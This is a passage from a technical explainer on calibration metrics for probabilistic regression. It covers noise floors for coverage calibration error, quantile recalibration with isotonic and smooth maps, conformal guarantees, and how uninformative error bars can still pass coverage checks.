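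Later authors changed the formula in several ways. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2026) credits Zelikman and colleagues with a root-mean-square version, which divides the sum by m and takes the square root. *Calibrated Reliable Regression using Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Cui, Hu and Zhu, 2020) instead averages the absolute gaps, because squaring numbers below 1 shrinks them and makes differences between models harder to see. It calls this average the expectation of coverage probability error (ECPE), and also reports the largest gap. ECPE uses prediction intervals, while *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2023) averages the absolute gaps at one-sided levels. Choosing between one-sided levels and central intervals affects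 the score even for unbiased forecasts. For the ten days, the mean absolute gap is 0.09 with one-sided levels and 0.20 with central intervals, because a central interval collects the errors from both of its ends.

With many evenly spaced levels, the mean absolute gap approaches the miscalibration area, which is the area between the curve and the diagonal. Dai and colleagues attribute this measure to Tran and colleagues. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) notes that keeping the area's sign can distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. This works for a curve of central intervals, but on a one-sided curve the signed area equals 0.5 minus the average PIT value, so it measures bias, and the two halves of an overconfident curve cancel.

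The same paper objects that the area mixes errors in the spread with errors in the shape of the distribution, since two distributions can have the same variance and very different quantiles. It recommends checks that compare the predicted variance with the squared errors. This is a good objection for a user who needs only a standard deviation, but a wrong shape is a real error for anyone who uses the intervals, as in the biomass maps.

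The simplest measure is the coverage of a single interval, often called the prediction interval coverage probability (PICP). Wibbeke and colleagues advise that it should be very close to the nominal level or marginally above it. PICP is easy to explain, but it doesn't measure coverage at other levels.

### Why the numbers do not compare

The forecaster who is always a little too cold has a known calibration curve, p², so each score has an exact value. The table uses the five levels at which *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) evaluates calibration: 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8.

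| Score | Levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0 | The five levels | Levels 0.01, 0.02, …, 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared gaps | 0.333 | 0.229 | 3.333 |
| Root-mean-square gap | 0.183 | 0.214 | 0.183 |
| Mean absolute gap | 0.165 | 0.210 | 0.167 |
| Largest gap | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Mean absolute gap, central intervals | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forecasts and outcomes are the same throughout, but the sum grows tenfold when the number of levels does. Averaging removes most of this effect. The five levels still give higher values because they are concentrated in the middle of the scale, where this forecaster's gaps are largest.

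With the ten levels, the sum can be at most 2.85, when every outcome falls below its 0.1 quantile or every outcome falls above its 0.9 quantile. A score of 0.3 is therefore about a tenth of the worst case. Wibbeke and colleagues give the range as 0 to m, which would make the same score about a thirtieth of the maximum.

The terminology is also confusing, because Chung and colleagues call the mean absolute gap the "expected calibration error", the same name used for the binned score in classification. They warn that differences in implementation often make published results incomparable, even when the metrics are similar. A paper that reports a coverage score therefore needs to state the levels, the weights, whether it divides by m, and whether the intervals are one-sided.

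### The score of a perfectly calibrated model

Even the true distribution does not score zero on a finite test set. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated and the n test cases are independent. Each PIT value is at or below p with probability p, so the number of such cases has a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing by n gives an observed share with mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n, and that variance is the expected squared gap. Adding up the levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0 with unit weights gives

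$$E\left[\sum_{j}(p_j-\hat p_j)^2\right] = \sum_{j}\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{n} = \frac{1.65}{n}.$$

The noise floor of the coverage calibration error is the average error a perfectly calibrated model would get. It is about 0.034 with 49 test cases and 0.165 with ten. The error for the ten days was 0.13, which is below this floor, so their U-shaped histogram is no evidence of overconfidence.

Because the gaps at neighbouring levels are positively correlated, the score varies a lot from one test set to another. For a calibrated model, its standard deviation is about 1.5/n, nearly as large as its mean. If a model is miscalibrated, sampling noise adds to the squared gap caused by the miscalibration. When the true coverage at level p is q, the expected squared gap is (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/n.

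Even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected mean absolute gap of about 0.31/√n. Using four times as many test cases halves this floor, whereas it cuts the squared score's floor to a quarter. In the simulation by Chung and colleagues, which used 100 test points, the true distribution scored 0.013, by chance well below its expected value of 0.031. Their four trained networks scored between 0.056 and 0.092. The best two, at 0.056 and 0.057, are too close to rank, because chance alone moves a calibrated model's score by about 0.014.

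Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, measured the effect of test-set size on four metrics. They trained an ensemble on simulated data, drew 100 test sets at each size, with sizes ranging from 8 to 65,536 cases, and averaged the metrics over them. The coverage calibration error was the most stable. They saw no meaningful bias in any metric beyond 64 cases, and all four were stable by about 1,000.

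How much the bias at 64 cases matters depends on the scores it is compared with. With ten levels and unit weights, it is 0.026, which is as large as many published scores. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues may have used a smaller scale, averaging over the levels instead of summing. In their tests on 1,000 cases, the true distributions scored between 0.0001 and 0.0003, which fits an average much better than a unit-weight sum, whose bias would be 0.0017.

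### The 2018 scores against the floor

Kuleshov and colleagues tested their recalibration method on eight datasets of 194 to 8,192 cases. They held out 25% of each for testing and averaged the scores over five random splits. The smallest test set therefore had about 49 cases.

Applying the floor requires knowing m. One of their figure captions describes ten intervals but lists eleven levels (0, 0.1, …, 1). The difference doesn't matter because the gaps at 0 and 1 are always zero for continuous forecasts. They do not state which levels they used for their table of scores, so the comparison here assumes the same ones. With twenty evenly spaced levels, the floor would be twice as high.

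The sizes of three of the datasets come from other papers, and the comparison assumes that those papers used the same versions. *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (2023) lists 392 cases for mpg (the fuel consumption of cars), and *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) lists 8,192 for kinematics (a robot arm). Dheur and Ben Taieb trained on 135 cases of cpu (computer performance), which were 65% of the data, so the full dataset would have about 208. The arrows show the scores before and after recalibration.

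| Dataset | Test cases | Noise floor | Bayesian linear regression | Neural network with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cpu | 52 | 0.032 | 0.074 → 0.025 | 0.163 → 0.065 |
| mpg | 98 | 0.017 | 0.053 → 0.057 | 0.102 → 0.021 |
| kinematics | 2,048 | 0.0008 | 0.024 → 0.006 | 0.043 → 0.016 |

Averaging five splits halves the standard deviation, to about 0.75/n, but does not change the floor. On cpu, the original linear model's score is almost three standard deviations above the floor, so the model is probably miscalibrated. The recalibrated score of 0.025 is below the floor. A perfectly calibrated model could easily have produced it, but so could a slightly miscalibrated one, because 52 cases are too few to tell them apart. On mpg, the linear model's rise from 0.053 to 0.057 is well within the noise, while the network's score falls from far above the floor to about the floor.

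The kinematics score of 0.006 is the lowest in the 2018 table, yet among the three recalibrated linear models, the evidence of remaining miscalibration is clearest for this one. The score is about seven times the floor and about 14 standard deviations above it, compared with about five standard deviations for mpg. Scores from datasets of different sizes should therefore each be compared with their own floor before being ranked. The kinematics error is still small in practical terms, corresponding to a typical gap of 2.5 percentage points.

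Later work has the same problem. *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* reports this score for three models on a set of 1,599 wines, using five folds of about 320 cases each. If it used the ten levels, the floor is 0.005. Two of the models scored 0.012 and 0.010, with standard errors of 0.005 and 0.004, so it is unclear which is better calibrated, or whether either is miscalibrated.

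### Tests of uniformity, and forecasts that depend on each other

A formal test calculates how often a perfectly calibrated model's curve would stray at least as far from the diagonal as the observed curve. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest distance between the curve and the diagonal. At the usual 5% significance level, it rejects calibration when that distance exceeds about 0.19 with 49 cases, or 0.03 with 2,048. Wu and Griffin also use the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to PIT values near 0 and 1, and Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares the histogram's counts with equal counts. Gneiting and Resin recommend tests based on the curve because these don't require choosing bins. With a large test set, any of these tests can reject a model whose calibration errors are too small to matter, so the size of the gap still needs reporting.

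Dheur and Ben Taieb ran such a test on neural networks for 57 datasets. For each dataset, they simulated 10,000 scores of a perfectly calibrated model and counted how many were at least as high as the network's score. For most datasets none were, which gives a p-value of zero. They also report that, after correcting for running 57 tests, they reject calibration for only 11 datasets. These two results can't both be right, because a p-value of zero survives that correction. The study supports the conclusion that many of these networks were miscalibrated, but the number is uncertain.

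All these tests, and the noise floor, assume independent cases. Daily forecasts often violate this assumption because a model that predicts too low a temperature on Monday is likely to do so again on Tuesday. A thousand such days carry less information than a thousand independent cases, so the variance of the observed shares exceeds p(1 − p)/n. The true noise floor is then higher, and the standard tests reject calibrated models too often.

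A test of uniformity also ignores the order of the PIT values. One-step-ahead forecasts that use all the available information should have PIT values that are independent as well as uniform, so Wu and Griffin test the two properties separately. They use the Ljung–Box test to look for correlations between PIT values up to four steps apart. Berkowitz's test converts the PIT values to a normal scale and jointly checks their mean, variance and correlation from one step to the next. For forecasts several steps ahead, some dependence is normal even when the model is right, because the same unexpected events affect the errors of consecutive forecasts.

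Errors can also be spatially dependent. Kuleshov and colleagues measured the calibration of a depth-estimation network over all the pixels of its test images, and recalibration lowered the score from 0.055 to 0.024. Neighbouring pixels on the same wall tend to have similar errors, so dividing 1.65 by the number of pixels would greatly underestimate the noise floor.

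## Recalibrating the predicted distribution with one learned map

A calibration curve shows how far the stated probabilities are off, so we can use it to correct them. If only 80 of 100 outcomes fall below their predicted 0.95 quantiles, the predicted 0.95 quantile is closer to a 0.8 quantile, and we can relabel it. Quantile recalibration, which Kuleshov and colleagues proposed in 2018, relabels every level at once. It does not change the trained model and needs only its predictive distributions and a set of cases with known outcomes.

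The idea is older than its use with neural networks. Brocklehurst, Chan and colleagues (1990), in *Recalibrating software reliability models*, estimated the relationship between predicted and true reliability and used it to improve later predictions. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, credit them with a version that uses the empirical distribution of the PIT values, which is essentially the 2018 method of Kuleshov and colleagues. Kuleshov and colleagues were inspired by Platt scaling, which corrects a classifier by fitting an S-shaped curve from its scores to the observed frequencies.

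### The algorithm

1. Take a trained model and a calibration set of n cases. Compute each case's PIT value F(y) from its own predictive distribution F.
2. For each of these PIT values p, compute P̂(p), the share of the n PIT values that are at or below p.
3. Fit an increasing function R to the n pairs (p, P̂(p)).
4. For every new case, replace the predicted distribution F(y) with R(F(y)).

For the third step, Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing sequence closest to the data in squared error. Given the heights 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6, it averages the two that are out of order and returns 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. In this algorithm, however, it leaves the heights unchanged, because the share of values at or below p never falls as p rises. As *Quantile Regularization* points out, the fit therefore passes through every point, so R is the empirical distribution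 of the calibration PIT values.

The fit determines R only at those n points, and descriptions differ on its shape between them. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) describes isotonic regression as piecewise constant, while *Quantile Regularization* describes it as piecewise linear. The choice hardly affects coverage when n is large, but it strongly affects the density.

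### Why the exact map works

Let R(p) = P(F(Y) ≤ p) be the exact map, which we would get from unlimited calibration data, and suppose it is continuous and strictly increasing. Then for every p between 0 and 1,

$$P\bigl(R(F(Y)) \le p\bigr) = P\bigl(F(Y) \le R^{-1}(p)\bigr)$$
$$= R\bigl(R^{-1}(p)\bigr) = p.$$

The first line follows from applying the inverse of R to both sides of the inequality, and the second follows from the definition of R. The new PIT values are therefore uniform, which is probabilistic calibration.

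The proof doesn't require F to be good, so even random error bars can pass the coverage check after recalibration. Because the check pools all cases, errors in opposite directions can still cancel, and correcting them requires a map that varies with the forecast or the outcome.

The same map gives a new density. If f is the predicted density and g is the density of the PIT values, Rumack and colleagues note that the recalibrated density is g(F(y)) f(y). Where outcomes land twice as often as the model expects, its density doubles. They use this to calculate the effect on the log score, which is taken here as minus the logarithm of the predicted density at the outcome, so that lower is better. The exact map lowers the expected log score by

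$$\int_0^1 g(p)\,\log g(p)\,dp.$$

This gain is zero if the PIT values are already uniform and positive otherwise. For example, if the truth is always a normal distribution with variance 1 and the forecast has variance 2, recalibration recovers the truth and gains about 0.097. If the model is already calibrated, any error in estimating the map makes its forecasts worse.

### A worked example

Suppose ten calibration cases give the PIT values in the top row below. The bottom row is the fitted map.

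| PIT value p | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(p) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Six of the ten values are below 0.1 or above 0.9, so the forecasts look overconfident. The model then issues a new forecast, a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2. Its central 60% interval runs from 8.3 (the 0.2 quantile) to 11.7 (the 0.8 quantile). Only four of the ten calibration outcomes fell inside the central 60% intervals of their own forecasts.

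We find the recalibrated quantiles by looking up each level in the R column and reading off p. R reaches 0.2 at p = 0.05, so the new 0.2 quantile is the old 0.05 quantile, 6.71. R reaches 0.8 at p = 0.93, so the new 0.8 quantile is the old 0.93 quantile, 12.95. The interval between them is almost twice as wide as before.

For normal forecasts, the map moves a given quantile by the same number of standard deviations in every forecast. The new 0.2 quantile is always 1.645 standard deviations below the original mean, instead of 0.84. If one forecast's 60% interval was three times as wide as another's, it still is after recalibration. The map can also change the shape and centre of a distribution. In this example, the new interval reaches further below 10 than above it, and the new median is 9.75.

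This example has only ten cases. Their coverage calibration error is 0.11, below the noise floor of 0.165, so the map may be correcting chance variation.

### The 2018 experiments

Kuleshov and colleagues recalibrated a Bayesian linear regression model and a neural network with two layers of 128 units and Monte Carlo dropout. They used eight datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of small benchmarks. For comparison, they also trained a deep ensemble of five networks and a network with concrete dropout, a variant that learns how often to switch units off. The table shows the coverage calibration error on the test data, with arrows from before to after recalibration.

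| Dataset | Bayesian linear regression | Dropout network | Concrete dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpg | 0.053 → 0.057 | 0.102 → 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.087 |
| auto | 0.175 → 0.029 | 0.205 → 0.017 | 0.103 | 0.242 |
| crime | 0.030 → 0.016 | 0.070 → 0.015 | 0.182 | 0.050 |
| kinematics | 0.024 → 0.006 | 0.043 → 0.016 | 0.228 | 0.027 |
| stocks | 0.163 → 0.052 | 0.183 → 0.024 | 0.039 | 0.229 |
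| cpu | 0.074 → 0.025 | 0.163 → 0.065 | 0.166 | 0.147 |
| bank | 0.073 → 0.083 | 0.134 → 0.057 | 0.177 | 0.126 |
| wine | 0.024 → 0.022 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.207 | 0.096 |

Recalibration improved the network on all eight datasets and lowered its average score from 0.125 to 0.030. The linear model improved on six and got slightly worse on mpg and bank. The recalibrated network also beat the ensemble and the concrete dropout network on every dataset, but that comparison is uneven because those two models were not recalibrated, although the method applies equally to them.

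The other three tests used larger problems. For the depth-estimation network, recalibration more than halved the score with no loss of accuracy. A recurrent network that forecast daily sales of one grocery item in four Ecuadorian stores was trained on data up to May 2016 and tested on data from June to December. Most outcomes fell outside the network's original 90% intervals, but about 90% fell inside the recalibrated ones.

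The last test examined whether better-calibrated forecasts lead to better decisions. A simulated agent ordered the grocery item in packs of 12, three days a week, at a cost of $1.29 and a sale price of $1.99, and threw away anything older than five days. It used the sales forecasts to plan 14 days ahead. It earned $61,690 with the recalibrated network, 1.3% more than with the deep ensemble ($60,894) and 2.7% more than with concrete dropout ($60,082). These results cover one item and were reported without error bars. The comparison doesn't include the same network without recalibration, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from the map.

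### Too little data, or the wrong data

In these experiments Kuleshov and colleagues fitted the map on the training set, although they advise using a separate calibration set. They say they saw no significant overfitting, but other researchers did. In *Quantile Regularization*, isotonic recalibration increased the calibration error on five of ten datasets for dropout networks and on seven for deep ensembles. The table shows four of the ten datasets, with errors in percent as published. The "penalty" columns are for the paper's own alternative, which adds a term to the training loss that grows as the PIT values depart from uniformity.

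| Dataset | Cases | Dropout network | With isotonic map | With penalty | Ensemble | With isotonic map | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wine | 1,599 | 8.9 | 17.4 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 35.4 | 7.2 |
| Kinematics | 8,192 | 12.4 | 0.5 | 11.6 | 1.2 | 19.1 | 1.5 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Year Prediction MSD | 515,345 | 8.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

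*Quantile Regularization* attributes the errors to isotonic regression overfitting small samples. This can't fully explain why the ensemble's error on kinematics rose from 1.2% to 19.1%, because thousands of PIT values were available to estimate the map. A more likely cause is the use of training data, which the paper describes as part of the method. The error bars look wider than necessary on the training cases, so the map narrows them. On the two largest datasets, a network of this size can't fit the training data as closely, and the map works almost perfectly.

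A genuine calibration set removes that bias but still has sampling error. In the worked example, a new PIT value is equally likely to take any of the 11 places among the ten calibration values. Six of those places lie between the second value and the eighth, so the recalibrated 60% interval covers 6/11 of outcomes on average, or about 55%. Its coverage for any one calibration set could easily be 40% or 70%, since the standard deviation from set to set is 14 percentage points. With 1,000 calibration cases, the standard deviation is about 1.5 points.

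Sampling error also limits when recalibration is worth doing. With the ten levels 0.1 to 1.0, estimating the map from n cases adds about 1.65/n to the expected score. This is the same noise floor as before, but it now comes from the calibration set. Recalibration will usually make a model worse if its true miscalibration is smaller than this.

Even a large calibration set can be unrepresentative. Rumack and colleagues found this in forecasts of an influenza season's peak week. Once the peak has passed, forecasters put nearly all their probability on the correct week, and PIT values cluster around 0.5, as they would for forecasts that are far too cautious. A map learned from those weeks makes forecasts too confident when applied earlier in the season, before the peak is known.

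### Steps and zero probabilities

If R is a step function, the recalibrated distribution puts all its probability on n points. In the example, 10% is at 5.89, another 10% at 6.71, and so on up to 14.65. Such a distribution has no density, so its log score is undefined. Its PIT values can only be multiples of 1/n. *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2026) reports a similar effect for a related method that also produces step-shaped distributions. Their PIT values on new data cluster at simple fractions, which earlier users probably missed because their histograms had wide bins.

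Joining the points with straight lines gives a density but cuts off its upper tail. In the example, R reaches 1 at the largest calibration PIT value, 0.99, and must stay at 1 above it. Outcomes above 14.65 therefore have zero probability, although the original forecast gave them a 1% chance. If one occurs, the recalibrated forecast's log score is infinite.

Suppose a test set of m cases comes from the same distribution as the n calibration cases. The largest of all n + m PIT values is equally likely to belong to any case, so it is in the test set with probability m/(n + m). If 15% of a dataset is used for calibration and 10% for testing, the chance of an infinite average log score is therefore 40%, however large the dataset is.

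Dividing the ranks by n + 1 instead of n avoids the infinity. In the example, R is then 10/11 at the largest PIT value, which leaves a probability of 1/11 for larger outcomes. Marx, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prove in *Modular Conformal Calibration* that with straight lines between these points, the coverage at every one-sided level, averaged over calibration sets, is within 1/(n + 1) of the nominal level.

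The straight-line map can have nearly perfect coverage and still clearly worsen the log score. If a model is already perfectly calibrated, the map worsens its expected log score by about 0.42 (one minus Euler's constant), whether the calibration set has a hundred cases or a million. More data shrink the gaps between neighbouring PIT values, but the gaps remain just as uneven relative to one another. A new outcome is more likely to land in a wide gap, where the line is too flat and the density too low.

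### Smoother maps

A smoother curve through the same points mostly fixes this. Dheur and Ben Taieb replace each step of the staircase with a small S-shaped curve centred on the same PIT value:

$$R(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(p-p_i)}}.$$

Here p₁ to p_n are the calibration PIT values and τ sets the steepness, which Dheur and Ben Taieb set to 100 in their first study. The slope of the sum is a smooth estimate of g. The S-curves near 0 and 1 put some probability outside that range, so they later reflected it back inside.

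Rumack and colleagues recalibrate the forecast with three maps and average the resulting densities, with weights chosen to give the best log score. The first map, and the most flexible, is a smooth increasing curve through the empirical distribution. The second is a beta distribution, which has only two parameters to estimate and can represent forecasts that are too narrow, too wide or biased, but its density in the tails is almost always zero or infinite. The third leaves the forecast unchanged, which protects against overfitting.

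They tested the combination on 27 influenza forecasters over nine seasons. They calibrated each forecast on data from other seasons, using only weeks within three weeks of the forecast's calendar date. For forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the log score improved for nearly every forecaster, and the recalibrated PIT values were nearly uniform for all but two. The gain in log score was close to the value of the integral given earlier, as expected from the theory. About three quarters of the forecasters improved at predicting the start of the season and the timing and height of its peak.

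Marx and colleagues compared maps on 17 datasets, reserving 20% of each for calibration. They also tried fitting the map to z-scores instead of PIT values. Computers round the PIT value to exactly 1 for any outcome more than about eight standard deviations above the mean, but the z-scores of such outcomes stay distinct. With z-scores, a small neural network that can only produce increasing curves had an average log score of 0.30, against 0.53 for straight lines. With PIT values, the neural network had no clear advantage, scoring 0.47 (standard error 0.14) against 0.43 for straight lines.

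They compared base models by recalibrating eight kinds of prediction, including single numbers with no uncertainty attached, and every kind reached an average calibration error below 0.007. The recalibrated predictions differed in sharpness. Their 95% intervals had an average width of 1.93 when the base model predicted a single number, 1.85 for a normal distribution and 1.63 for ten quantiles. Calibration after recalibration is therefore little help in choosing a base model.

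### What conformal prediction adds

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn a model's predictions into sets with a guaranteed probability of containing the outcome. The guarantee comes from the same ranking argument that gave 6/11 above. If the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new PIT value falls at or below the k-th smallest calibration value with probability k/(n + 1). To cover a proportion α, the method takes the smallest k for which this probability is at least α.

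Dheur and Ben Taieb prove that dividing by n + 1 instead of n in the staircase map makes quantile recalibration a case of conformal prediction, with all the values below a quantile as the prediction set. The table compares the two divisors for the new forecast in the worked example, with coverage averaged over calibration sets of ten cases.

| Level | Quantile, dividing by 10 | Coverage | Quantile, dividing by 11 | Coverage |
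|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.75 | 45% | 10.25 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 12.95 | 73% | 13.50 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 13.50 | 82% | 14.65 | 91% |
| 0.95 | 14.65 | 91% | infinite | 100% |

With ten calibration cases, dividing by 10 gives too little coverage at every level. The conformal version always gives at least the nominal coverage, but it returns infinity for the 0.95 quantile because ten cases are too few to estimate it. With 1,000 calibration cases the two versions are nearly identical, so the guarantee matters most when data are scarce.

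The guarantee holds for any model and any continuous distribution of outcomes, but only on average over both possible calibration sets and new cases. An unlucky calibration set can make the intervals too narrow for as long as it remains in use. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which fails when the future differs from the past, as in the influenza season.

The smooth and straight-line maps don't have the exact guarantee. Marx and colleagues describe a version that has it at every level at once. It adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the rank, but its distributions are jagged and partly random. In their tests, this version didn't generally improve calibration, because all the maps were already nearly perfectly calibrated. They also found that central intervals from recalibrated distributions and intervals from conformal prediction both had the nominal coverage, and that the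 conformal ones were slightly narrower.

Pion and Vazquez faced the same trade-off with Gaussian processes. Their conformal method produced distributions that came with a guarantee but were step-shaped, which makes them awkward for algorithms that use them to decide where to sample next. Their alternative fits a smooth family of bell-like curves to the standardised errors, which yields usable formulas but loses the guarantee.

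### A comparison on 57 datasets

In 2023, Dheur and Ben Taieb compared recalibration with applying penalties during training. They used three types of neural network. Two predicted a mixture of three normal distributions and differed in the loss they minimised, and the third predicted 64 quantiles. They divided each dataset, of up to 50,000 cases, into 65% for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 10% for testing, and averaged the results over five random divisions.

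Both approaches improved calibration, but recalibration improved it significantly more for all three types of network. Dheur and Ben Taieb attribute the difference to the conformal guarantee. The use of fresh data probably matters at least as much, since a penalty can only make PIT values uniform on the training cases. On the two largest of the four datasets in the table above, the penalty removed 30% to 65% of the error and the map removed more than 95%, which fits this explanation.

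The ranking changed for other measures. The straight-line map significantly worsened the log score, as the calculated loss of 0.42 would suggest, while the smooth map improved calibration with little harm to the score. For the two mixture networks, recalibration also gave a worse continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) than the penalties did. The CRPS measures how far the predictive distribution lies from the outcome. This comparison favours the penalties, because Dheur and Ben Taieb set the strength of the penalties so that the CRPS on validation data would rise by no more than 10%. Using a penalty and then recalibrating did not significantly improve calibration, and it worsened both scores.

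### Building the map into training

Recalibration normally starts once training has ended, so the network never learns that a correction will follow. Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024), in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, put the map inside the training loop. At each step their method computes the PIT values of the current batch of 512 cases, builds the smooth map from them, and adjusts the network to improve the log score of the recalibrated distribution. The loss for each case is

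$$-\log f(y) - \log g(F(y)),$$

where f is the network's own density and g is the slope of the map. After training, they discard the batch maps and fit a final one on a separate calibration set.

Averaged over the batch, the second term is lowest when the PIT values are far from uniform, so it pushes the network's own distributions away from calibration, the opposite of what the penalty in *Quantile Regularization* does. The miscalibration does no harm, because the map corrects it afterwards. Training can therefore improve what the map can't, such as the network's ability to distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

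Dheur and Ben Taieb trained 81,926 models on the same collection of 57 datasets. Their method had a significantly better log score than ordinary training, with or without recalibration afterwards, even though the models that weren't recalibrated could also train on the calibration cases. The recalibrated models were all about equally well calibrated, and the CRPS did not differ significantly. Each training step took nearly twice as long with their method.

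They also tried computing the map only once at the start, treating it as fixed when adjusting the network, and replacing the PIT values with freely learned numbers. Each change worsened the log score, so the benefit depends on the network and the map adapting to each other. The benefit was largest for networks that predict a single normal distribution. For networks that predict a mixture of ten normal distributions, which can take almost any shape, the advantage over ordinary training without recalibration was no longer significant.

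The log score can mislead when outcomes repeat. In 13 of the 57 datasets, more than half of the outcomes take one of ten values, and a model can get an excellent log score by placing narrow spikes of density on those values. The new method did especially well on these datasets, and Dheur and Ben Taieb treat them separately to avoid biasing the comparison.

### Tests in 2026

The 2018 method remains a standard baseline. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* retested it in October 2026 on benchmark datasets of 768 to 45,730 cases, with Bayesian linear regression and dropout networks similar to those of 2018. The method again improved overall calibration, but when the researchers split the outcomes into five ranges from low to high and checked each one, the forecasts were still badly miscalibrated.

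Their second test used a stronger model, a set of four neural networks that forecast hourly German electricity prices for 2019 and 2020. They refitted the map every week on forecasts from the previous 182 days.

| | Before | After quantile recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage calibration error, all prices | 0.0009 | 0.0008 |
| The same error within negative prices | 0.0611 | 0.0636 |
| CRPS, in euros per megawatt-hour | 2.65 | 2.67 |

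The original forecasts were already close to calibrated overall, so the map had almost nothing to correct, and its estimation error made the CRPS slightly worse. It also did not improve the forecasts of negative prices, which occur in about 2% of hours, too few to have much influence on a map fitted to all hours.

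## Why uninformative error bars can pass the coverage check

Quantile recalibration gives almost any model the right average coverage, even one whose error bars are unrelated to its errors. Levi and colleagues argued that the algorithm works as intended, but that the definition of probabilistic calibration is too weak if random error bars can satisfy it. They traced the weakness to averaging over the whole dataset.

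Errors can cancel between any cases in the coverage score, not only between cases with similar forecasts as in the ECE. The total number of misses can therefore be exactly right even when narrow intervals miss too often and wide ones too rarely.

### Uniform PIT values from a random scale

Levi and colleagues proved their point with an example that needs no recalibration. The outcome Y always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The forecaster ignores everything about the case, draws an independent number Z from the same normal distribution, and predicts a Cauchy distribution centred at 0 with scale |Z|. A Cauchy distribution is a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no mean or variance. Half of the predicted distribution's probability lies between −|Z| and |Z|.

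If C is the cumulative distribution function of the Cauchy distribution with scale 1, the PIT value of a case is

$$F(Y) = C\!\left(\frac{Y}{|Z|}\right).$$

Because Y is symmetric around zero, Y/|Z| has the same distribution as Y/Z. This is a ratio of two independent standard normal variables, so it follows a Cauchy distribution with scale 1, whose distribution function is C. Applying a continuous variable's own distribution function to it gives a uniform variable, so the PIT values are exactly uniform.

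For example, the central 50% interval runs from −|Z| to |Z|, so it contains the outcome when |Y| is smaller than |Z|. Because |Y| and |Z| are independent draws from the same distribution, this happens half of the time. Overall coverage is therefore exactly 50%, but an individual interval's coverage depends heavily on the scale that the forecaster happened to draw.

| Scale drawn | Coverage of the central 50% interval | Coverage of the central 90% interval |
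|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 68% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 95% | nearly 100% |

The Cauchy distribution is an unusual choice. Levi and colleagues note that a version with normal forecasts exists, although its outcomes follow an unfamiliar distribution. If the outcomes and forecasts are both normal, random widths show up in the coverage check, because dividing a normal error by a randomly varying standard deviation gives z-scores with heavier tails than a normal distribution. After recalibration, the forecasts pass the check, because recalibration replaces the normal shape with the shape of the z-scores.

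### Random error bars in a simulation and on road scenes

Levi and colleagues used a simulation with 50,000 cases to show that uninformative error bars can pass the coverage check. Each input x was a random number between 0.1 and 1, and the outcome came from a normal distribution with mean x and standard deviation x. They trained a four-layer network to predict the outcome, but drew the standard deviation for each case's error bar at random between 1 and 10. They then applied quantile recalibration using 6,000 separate cases.

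The recalibrated forecasts had an almost perfect calibration curve, but a plot of their standard deviations against the true ones showed no relationship. If the network's means are exact, the recalibrated 90% interval extends about 0.265 times the randomly drawn standard deviation to either side of the mean, a distance between 0.26 and 2.65. When the true standard deviation is 1, the interval's coverage is therefore between 21% and 99%, depending on the draw.

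For comparison, they trained a network to predict the standard deviation on the same data, and it learned the correct values almost perfectly. After recalibration, its coverage results were nearly the same as those of the random error bars. They could easily distinguish the two using their own definition, variance calibration, because with random error bars the mean squared error is about the same at every predicted variance.

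They repeated the test on KITTI, a collection of road photographs, using a detector that draws boxes around cars and pedestrians. The detector predicts each box's horizontal and vertical position, width and height. They added a branch that outputs a standard deviation for each of these and left it at its random starting weights. They recalibrated on about 6,000 images and tested on about 1,500, which contained 37,000 objects. After recalibration, the untrained error bars for horizontal position were almost perfectly calibrated according to the coverage check.

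This test is less controlled than the simulation because an untrained branch still computes its output from the image. Random weights therefore don't guarantee that the error bars are unrelated to the errors, although the plots of actual against predicted error suggest that they were unrelated here. The 2022 journal version leaves out the test but keeps the proof and the simulation.

### Error bars the wrong way round

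Error bars can also be worse than random and still pass the coverage check. Suppose that the errors are normal and the predicted means are correct. Half of all cases are quiet, with a true standard deviation of 1, and half are noisy, with a true standard deviation of 3. The model swaps the two values, predicting a standard deviation of 3 for the quiet cases and 1 for the noisy ones.

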